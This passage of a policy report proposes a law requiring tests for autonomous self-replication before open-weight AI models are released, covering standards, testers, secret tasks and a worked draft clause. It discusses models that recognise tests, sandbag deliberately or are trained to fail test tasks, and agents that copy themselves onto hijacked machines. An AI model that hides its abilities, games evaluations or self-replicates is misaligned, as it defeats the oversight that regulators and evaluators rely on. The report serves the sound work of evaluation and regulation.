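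Another objection is that a threshold would help China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* starts from the fact that Chinese labs are now the global default for open-weight AI, and proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. The concern is reasonable, since a rule that binds only American developers could send their users to Chinese models without making anyone safer. Exempting models that add nothing to what is already public would reduce the problem.

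The law could also combine the threshold with a safe harbour that protects developers who run the full test and score below the cut-off. This would give them something in return for the cost of testing. Without a testing condition, the safe harbour would protect careless developers as well as careful ones.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument is persuasive for hosted models, because outsiders can read a safety report and press the company to fix its product. But SB 53 allows a developer to publish the report together with the weights, when outside pressure can no longer change the release. Legislators who don't want a threshold could at least require open-weight developers to publish their test results 30 days before the weights.

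Finally, a government could use its power to block models to target companies it dislikes. Developers have good reason to fear this after the Mythos and Fable letter, which cited no published standard. But the government sent that letter under existing law, so rejecting a new release law wouldn't remove the danger. A statute with a stated cut-off and a quick appeal would protect developers better, if it also barred officials from blocking a release by other means.

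## Writing the test into technical standards and choosing who runs it

A technical standard is a better place than a statute for a regulator to publish a detailed test protocol. The protocol for a replication test would cover the scaffold, the token budget, the grading rules and dozens of other settings, and testers would want to change some of them several times a year. A technical standard is a written specification that a recognised body publishes for others to follow. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding.

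### How a standard gets legal force

A law can require people to follow a named standard. US federal regulations can do this only for a particular edition, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. State laws can be looser. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A NIST testing guide therefore already matters in California, though a developer could comply by describing an approach that uses very little of it.

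The EU relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it has met the matching legal requirement, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method but then has to show that the method meets the requirement. For general-purpose models, companies can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists, but following the Code doesn't create the same formal presumption.

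Governments can also enforce a standard by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. US federal agencies may use only encryption products that have passed tests under a NIST standard, FIPS 140. Accredited private laboratories run the tests, and NIST and its Canadian partner check the results. A purchasing rule like this puts pressure on companies that want government customers, but not on a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't seek government contracts.

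A standards body can revise its documents without a vote in the legislature, but the process can stall. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on its draft guide to benchmark tests. It closed comments on the second draft of its guide to misuse risk in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the agency as still processing the comments. International standards typically take about three years. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, so a regulator should give the test protocol to a body that can publish a revision within weeks.

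### Separating the method from the pass mark

A release threshold needs the same division of responsibility as a drunk-driving limit, where a technical standard explains how to measure alcohol accurately and a legislature decides how much a driver may have. A standards committee is well suited to settling how testers should count tokens or grade transcripts, but not to deciding how much risk the public should accept, particularly when developers supply many of its members.

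The regulator still has to watch the committee's work, because changing the test method also changes what the cut-off means. Suppose the cut-off is 36% and a new edition of the protocol, with a better scaffold, raises every model's score by eight percentage points. The models are no more dangerous, but those that used to score between 28% and 36% would now fail. The regulator should run both editions on the same models and move the cut-off before the new edition takes effect.

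### What the current documents require

NIST's work comes mainly from CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to an NSA (2026) press release. NIST's AI 800 series has three parts, on misuse risk, automated benchmark tests and statistical models. The main European document is the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter has an appendix on evaluation quality. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish standards on managing AI, and China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes tests for generative AI services.

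| Document | Status | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse risk | Second public draft, January 2025; voluntary | None |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmark tests | First public draft, January 2026; voluntary | None |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistical models | Published February 2026; a technical report | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | None; each developer sets its own |
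| European harmonised standards | Late; the Commission's request covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring software | None for dangerous capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published 2023; companies can get certified | None |
| China's TC260-003 | Technical document, 2024; a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025 | 90% acceptable answers and 95% refusals, mostly on forbidden content |

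The only pass marks in the table apply to what a model refuses to say, which is of little use for open weights. The other entries leave it to someone else to set a pass mark.

The documents are more helpful on elicitation. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* advises evaluators to get the highest score they can by adjusting prompts, adjusting scaffolds and fine-tuning. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for the difference when they interpret the result. One way is to make the task easier, such as by dividing it into pieces. A regulator that does this should reduce the safety margin accordingly, or it will count the same shortfall twice. The EU Code also asks for elicitation that matches what misusers could realistically achieve.

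The documents describe good practice for trials but don't set a minimum number. Under the EU appendix, results should be valid, reproducible and drawn from large enough samples, and CAISI's statistical report explains how to analyse them. A developer could follow this advice with 30 runs or 300. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) by The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, the benchmark draft treats the scaffold, the budgets for tokens, time and money, and the stopping rule as protocol settings. The Box Commons also asked NIST to address tests used for certification. The request is sensible because NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who run and report tests, and a company contesting a refusal needs firmer rules than those staff do.

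Testers often can't attempt the real harmful task, and NIST's most useful advice on success criteria is to choose a substitute that is at least as easy. A model that fails the substitute would then probably fail at the real task. NIST also suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear, much like the two-stage testing of modified models suggested earlier.

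NIST is drafting separate guidance for studies that measure how much AI helps people. It announced a first draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. A biology threshold based on studies with human participants would need guidance of this kind.

None of these documents deals properly with open weights. Under the misuse draft, testers should consider attackers who have a model's parameters, and leave a larger margin when the harm is more severe or less certain. But the draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude the 9-billion-parameter model that installed AI on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that open-source developers and communities work more closely on disclosing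 risks and defining prohibited uses, but it attaches no test to these recommendations. Tse and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release and acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds for open-weight models.

METR's template for a company safety framework, which draws on the EU Code, gives an example of a measurable level for cyber capability. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this figure. AISI has since estimated that the strongest models can handle 14-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time, which is well past METR's example.

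### Developers, auditors and governments as testers

The **developer** is the cheapest tester. It already has the weights, the hardware and the people who trained the model, and it can start before training ends. But it also wants to release the model, and the easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into elicitation. Even a conscientious team may stop looking for a better scaffold once the model has passed. NIST advises choosing testers who are independent of the developer and have no incentives that conflict with finding problems.

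A **private auditor** is formally independent, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. A release law could copy all three measures by requiring developers to pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to hire auditors, assign them at random and recheck some of their results.

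Auditors may have other ties to the industry. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has built DualChem, a test of dangerous chemistry capabilities, with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test should help government agencies judge a model's risk. But Meta, which has published open-weight models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale therefore shouldn't run DualChem on Meta's models, although Meta's stake doesn't make the test itself bad.

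People also move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, lists two contributors who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. A third has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. The field is small, so an audit rule should make auditors wait, perhaps for a year, before working for a company whose model they tested.

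A **government body** has no client to please and can hold secret information. But officials may be under political pressure to block or clear a particular company's model, and governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. A government can also keep too much secret, and developers can't prepare for a test they haven't read. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

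The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as "trust but verify". Under the law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies are responsible for checking their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Access and time

Outside testers often get too little of both. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. They propose three levels:

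- **AL1:** testers can send the model prompts and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it.
- **AL2:** testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words, and get substantial information.
- **AL3:** testers have full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it, and comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

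Charnock and colleagues think AL3 may suit cases where the decision to deploy a model depends on the test result, as it does with a release threshold. Testers need to be able to fine-tune an open-weight model to find out what its users could make it do.

Companies usually resist giving testers deep access because they fear leaks of trade secrets. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less reason to worry, though it still has good reason to protect its training data and methods. The weights also need protection until the release decision, since a leak during the test would amount to a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where testers can read documents but not take them away.

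Testers also have little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but a release test with adversarial fine-tuning could take months. Under a release rule, the testing period should begin only when the testers have the final weights running on their machines. Otherwise, a developer could use up the period by sending files late.

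### Secret test items

Some test items are themselves dangerous, because a realistic biology question with its correct answer can give away part of the instructions for making a weapon. NIST advises caution about sharing detailed threat scenarios or information on specific pathogens, and notes that developers may lack the expertise to assess such risks. A government laboratory with cleared staff is therefore best placed to run the hardest biology tests. Replication tests are easier to share because most of the tasks resemble ordinary system administration, though the specific machines and flaws used in them should stay secret.

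If a developer challenges a result, the experts who examine secret items on its behalf would also need clearance.

### Capacity and accreditation

Paskov and colleagues looked at 37 families of open-weight models released over about 16 months. If every family needed a four-month test, around nine teams would be working at once. With five engineers and two subject experts per team, as in the earlier illustration, they would need about 65 people. If a cheap screening test cleared three-quarters of the families, two or three teams would be enough. A government could staff those teams itself, but it would need private auditors to handle a rush of releases.

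Those auditors would need accreditation, which is an official body's confirmation that a laboratory is competent. ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for testing laboratories, and NIST already runs an accreditation programme. Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which they measure samples whose true values the organisers know. An AI version could give each laboratory the weights of several models, including one that can replicate but has been trained to hide it. A laboratory that missed it would not get accreditation. The regulator could also send the same model to two laboratories and investigate if their scores differed by more than a few points.

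A White House task force has until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Without an established scheme for assessing auditors' competence, the task force will probably have to assess it itself.

### Training on the test

Once a score decides whether a developer may publish a model, the developer has a reason to improve the score without making the model less dangerous. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST's draft AI 200-2, a guide to designing AI evaluations, warns about this by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft, on which NIST took comments until 6 October, encourages organisations to build customised tests. Under a release rule, only the regulator could be allowed to customise the test, because a common cut-off would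 be meaningless if each developer designed its own.

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, and leaked answers push those scores up. A release test gives developers a reason to want low scores, so one who knew the tasks could train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving the same ability intact on other tasks.

The main safeguard is a set of tasks that developers never see. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that scores models on such data. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Open weights make the tasks easier to protect because testers can run the model on their own sealed machines. If they test a model on the developer's servers instead, the developer may be able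 to record every task.

The regulator can also compare a model's scores on public practice tasks with its scores on secret tasks of similar difficulty. If the model succeeds on 5% of the practice tasks and 40% of the secret ones, somebody has probably trained it to fail the practice set.

### Choosing favourable runs

A developer who tests ten versions of a model and submits only the lowest-scoring one may be submitting a score that was low by chance. Pre-registration helps prevent this. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for pre-registering an AI evaluation and reporting it afterwards. Two of its authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the protocol may become part of official practice.

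A written plan doesn't prove that the developer followed it. The tester should keep complete logs of every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, and a second team should repeat a random sample of the runs. The tester should also record a digital fingerprint of the weights before the first run, so that when the developer publishes the model, anyone can check that the files are the ones that passed.

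### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and models may then behave differently. More realistic tests help but can't solve the problem, because a sealed network always differs from the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's written reasoning can also help testers tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of capability, but that reasoning doesn't always include why the model acted as it did.

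Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to detect. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or a model could do it because of goals it picked up in training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training worked much better at bringing out the models' abilities. Even a single correct demonstration of a task consistently restored the full performance of the models that were holding back.

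The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious drawback for investigating deception, but it hardly matters when deciding whether to release open weights. People who download the model can do the same training, so the higher score is the relevant one whether the model hid the ability or learned it quickly.

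Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model fails every attempt on purpose, so testers should begin by training the model on demonstrations, such as transcripts in which a different model completes a similar replication task. If no person or model has ever completed a task, testers would have no demonstrations, and a low score would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

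## A draft clause applied to one hypothetical model

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that nobody should release a frontier model that fails a mandatory review. A law based on that idea has to define failure, and a drafter might try to do it in one sentence:

> No person may publish the weights of an AI model that replicates itself autonomously in 20% or more of attempts.

The 20% and all the figures for Model M in this example are invented. Model M is an open-weight model that its developer wants to publish. It has to complete four stages to replicate.

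| Stage | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | 0.6 |
| Deploy a copy of itself | 0.8 |
| Keep the copy running | 0.7 |
| Earn money to pay for it | 0.5 |

If the stages are independent, Model M completes all four in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 16.8% of attempts. That is below 20%, so the developer may publish.

### How the verdict depends on measurement

The one-sentence clause leaves the method of measurement open. A tester could reach any of these results with the same weights:

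| What the tester measures | Calculation | Result (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task success, with refusals removed | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 16.8% | Cleared |
| The same, but the model refuses nine attempts in ten | 16.8% ÷ 10 | 1.7% | Cleared |
| Average stage score | (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 4 | 65% | Blocked |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 1 − 0.832¹⁰ | 84% | Blocked |
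| Whole-task success with a scaffold that adds 0.1 to each stage | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 30% | Blocked |
| Whole-task success if the copy needn't earn money | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 34% | Blocked |

Real tests have produced gaps of this kind. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents complete long jobs through web services. It left one model out of its ranking because a safety filter declined 87.8% of the model's runs, though the model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed. Counting the declined runs as failures would have given the model a pass rate of about 11%. The filter was part of the hosted service, so it would not come with published weights. In tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4's replication rate was 33% without refusals and 15% with them, so a 20% limit would fall between the two.

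The same tests show how misleading an average across steps can be. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to complete nine successive steps to produce a working copy. Its average success rate per step was 85%, but it finished only 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

The word "replicates" is just as open to interpretation. In one setting of *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, agents worked on a prepared cluster of machines, and Qwen2.5 72B replicated in every run. On that evidence, the one-sentence clause would have blocked the release of a model from 2024.

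Measurement choices can also hide each other's effects. This table combines three of them for Model M, assuming that it refuses at random:

| Version tested (all figures invented) | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals left in, original scaffold | 1.7% | 16% |
| Refusals left in, better scaffold | 3% | 26% |
| Refusals removed, original scaffold | 16.8% | 84% |
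| Refusals removed, better scaffold | 30% | 97% |

With refusals left in, the better scaffold raises the single-attempt score by barely one percentage point, so a tester might conclude that scaffolds hardly matter for this model. A developer could also agree to the ten-attempt measure, which sounds strict, and still pass with a score of 16% if the model kept refusing and the tester used the original scaffold.

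### Why the independence assumptions are doubtful

The 16.8% figure depends on the assumption that failures at different stages are unrelated. Without that assumption, Model M's stage rates are compatible with any whole-task rate from 0 to 50%.

Wan and colleagues could check the assumption because they tested the same tasks separately and in chains. Multiplying the separate success rates gave a predicted completion rate of 41% for the 20-task chains, but the models completed 74%. Part of the gap arose because grading in the chain tests skipped some intermediate checks. The researchers think the rest probably reflects real ability, since a model that completes the early tasks in a simulated environment tends to complete the later ones. If Model M behaved the same way, its true rate could easily exceed 20%.

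The error can also be in the opposite direction. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a stage's success rate measured on separate inputs may not hold when the stage starts from earlier stages' output. Lin, Lan and colleagues also found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that errors at different steps of an agent's run are linked.

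Repeated attempts aren't independent either. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compares 144 pairs of agent runs that continued from the same point with the same action. In 134 pairs (93%), both runs succeeded or both failed. If the outcomes had been unrelated, about 53% would have matched.

The 84% in the first results table is therefore a maximum. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the target, the chance of at least one success is at most the figure from the independent formula and usually lower. Suppose Model M always succeeds against 16.8% of targets and never against the others. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen target then have a 16.8% chance of producing at least one success, and the verdict in the 84% row changes to "cleared".

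### Ten trials or fourteen

Suppose everyone agrees to use the better scaffold, so that Model M's true rate is 30% and the clause should block it. The tester runs ten trials and clears any model with an observed rate below 20%, which means no more than one success. Model M still passes about 15% of the time. The same test has about a 52% chance of blocking a model with a true rate of 16.8%, which is under the limit.

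The regulator could instead require the 95% upper bound on the success rate to be below 20%. If no trial succeeds, the bound is 26% after ten trials, 20.6% after thirteen and 19.3% after fourteen, so a model needs at least fourteen trials to pass. If Model M's true success rate is 30%, it would pass a fourteen-trial test about 0.7% of the time.

This protection would make it hard for models just under the limit to pass. A model at 16.8% would pass the fourteen-trial test about 8% of the time, and would need a test plan of roughly 1,300 trials for a 90% chance of passing. A model at 2% would pass the short test 75% of the time. In practice, the fourteen-trial rule clears models that almost never replicate, and a developer with a model anywhere near 20% would need a much longer test.

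Fourteen trials are enough only if they are independent. If the tester attacked one server fourteen times and the correlation between runs were 0.3, the runs would provide about as much evidence as three independent trials, and the upper bound would be around 65%.

### The clause rewritten

A usable clause must settle each of these choices. The figures in this version are invented too, and "the Schedule" is a technical annex that the regulator publishes.

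> 1. No developer may publish the weights of a covered model until the regulator has certified that its replication rate is below 20%.
> 2. The replication rate is the share of targets in the Schedule's class on which the model would complete a replication in a single run.
> 3. A model completes a replication when, with no human help after the run starts, it puts a copy of itself on a machine that the tester did not give it, and the copy (a) still works after 24 hours and one restart, (b) earns its running costs or has none, and (c) starts its own attempt to replicate.
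> 4. The tester must use a version of the model that does not refuse, after further training up to the budget in the Schedule.
> 5. The tester must use the reference scaffold and at least two current public scaffolds, with the tools and token limit in the Schedule.
> 6. With each scaffold, the tester must make at least 14 runs, each on a different, randomly chosen target that the developer has not seen. The tester must fix the number of runs before the first one.
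> 7. The tester must judge each run by the state of the machines, and must replace any run that ends in a refusal or an equipment fault.
> 8. The regulator may certify the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its replication rate is below 20% with every scaffold. An unfinished test is not a pass.
> 9. The certificate covers only the exact weights that the developer submitted. "The Schedule" means its first edition.

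Each phrase is there to prevent a particular failure:

| Phrase | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| "until the regulator has certified" | A developer publishes an untested model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous |
| "share of targets, in the class" | One familiar server decides the result |
| "complete a replication in a single run" | A tester averages the stages (65%) or counts ten attempts as one (84%) |
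| "no human help after the run starts" | A person repairs the installation and the model gets the credit |
| "a machine that the tester did not give it" | Copying files to a machine that the agent already controls counts as success |
| "24 hours and one restart" | A copy that answers one greeting and then stops counts as success |
| "earns its running costs or has none" | The test misses a worm that runs on hijacked machines |
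| "starts its own attempt" | A copy that can't spread counts as success |
| "does not refuse" | Refusals cut the score to 1.7% |
| "further training up to the budget" | Someone else trains the model's weakest stage after release |
| "at least two current public scaffolds" | A scaffold that suits the model badly gives 16.8% instead of 30% |
| "tools and token limit" | The tester stops runs before the model can finish |
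| "at least 14 runs" | The tester stops at ten, which can't rule out a 20% rate |
| "each on a different target, chosen at random" | Repeated runs on one server pass as independent evidence |
| "that the developer has not seen" | The developer trains the model to fail the test tasks |
| "fix the number of runs" | The tester stops when the results look good |
| "state of the machines" | The agent's own report decides the result |
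| "replace any run" | A refusal or a crash counts as inability |
| "upper bound" | A model at 30% passes through luck |
| "with every scaffold" | The developer submits only the lowest score |
| "An unfinished test is not a pass" | A developer publishes because time has run out |
| "only the exact weights" | The developer tests one version and publishes another |
| "its first edition" | Whoever edits the Schedule changes the law |

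The opening phrase of the rewritten clause requires developers to obtain a satisfactory result as well as cooperate with the evaluation. By contrast, a 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have prohibited deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme.

The single-run rule resembles the scoring in *StructureClaw* (2026), a test of structural engineering agents. A run in that test gets credit only if every required check succeeds.

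Inspecting the machines prevents the test from counting too many or too few successes. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that agents claimed far more successes than manual checks confirmed. But in 77% of the failures that Wan and colleagues analysed on their longest chains, the agent had done the work correctly and then submitted an answer that the grader rejected. Similarly, an agent that leaves a working copy behind has replicated even if its final report is muddled.

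The grading software also needs testing. Wan and colleagues ran the usual checks with a reference solution and an idle agent. They also corrupted the evidence for a correct solution and required their grader to reject it. A reviewer still found six ways to fool the grader, so the Schedule should also require an outsider to try to fool it.

Under the rewritten clause, the regulator would almost certainly block Model M. The clause counts the result with the better scaffold, so the model's rate is at least 30%. The rate would be about 50% if all the copies ran on hijacked machines and had no costs to cover. (The invented figures don't cover condition 3(c), so this assumes that every surviving copy starts its own attempt.) Further training could only strengthen the case for blocking the model.

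### What still needs judgement

The clause specifies the method, but the 20% threshold needs a separate justification. At a 20% success rate, a copy that makes five attempts on suitable targets produces one new copy on average. Even a model at 19% has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The regulator has to account for this and subtract the safety margin before choosing the threshold.

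Somebody also has to choose the class of targets. Fourteen servers with one easy flaw each would give a much higher rate than fourteen well-defended ones. The upper bound covers the wider class only if the sample represents it, so CAISI's distinction between accuracy on the tested questions and accuracy on the wider set applies here. Criminals look for easy targets, so the class should lean towards badly maintained machines, but how far is debatable.

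Testers will disagree about whether some runs were genuine attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses that question separately from how well the agent then scored, as clause 7 does. An open refusal is easy to recognise, but an agent that tries one password and gives up may be unable to continue or may be holding back, and a human reviewer has to decide whether to replace the run.

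The Schedule would take a lot of work. NIST writes that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A regulator would face the same problem with the training budget, the reference scaffold and the set of secret targets. It would also have to decide which models are "covered", and whether to exempt a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.
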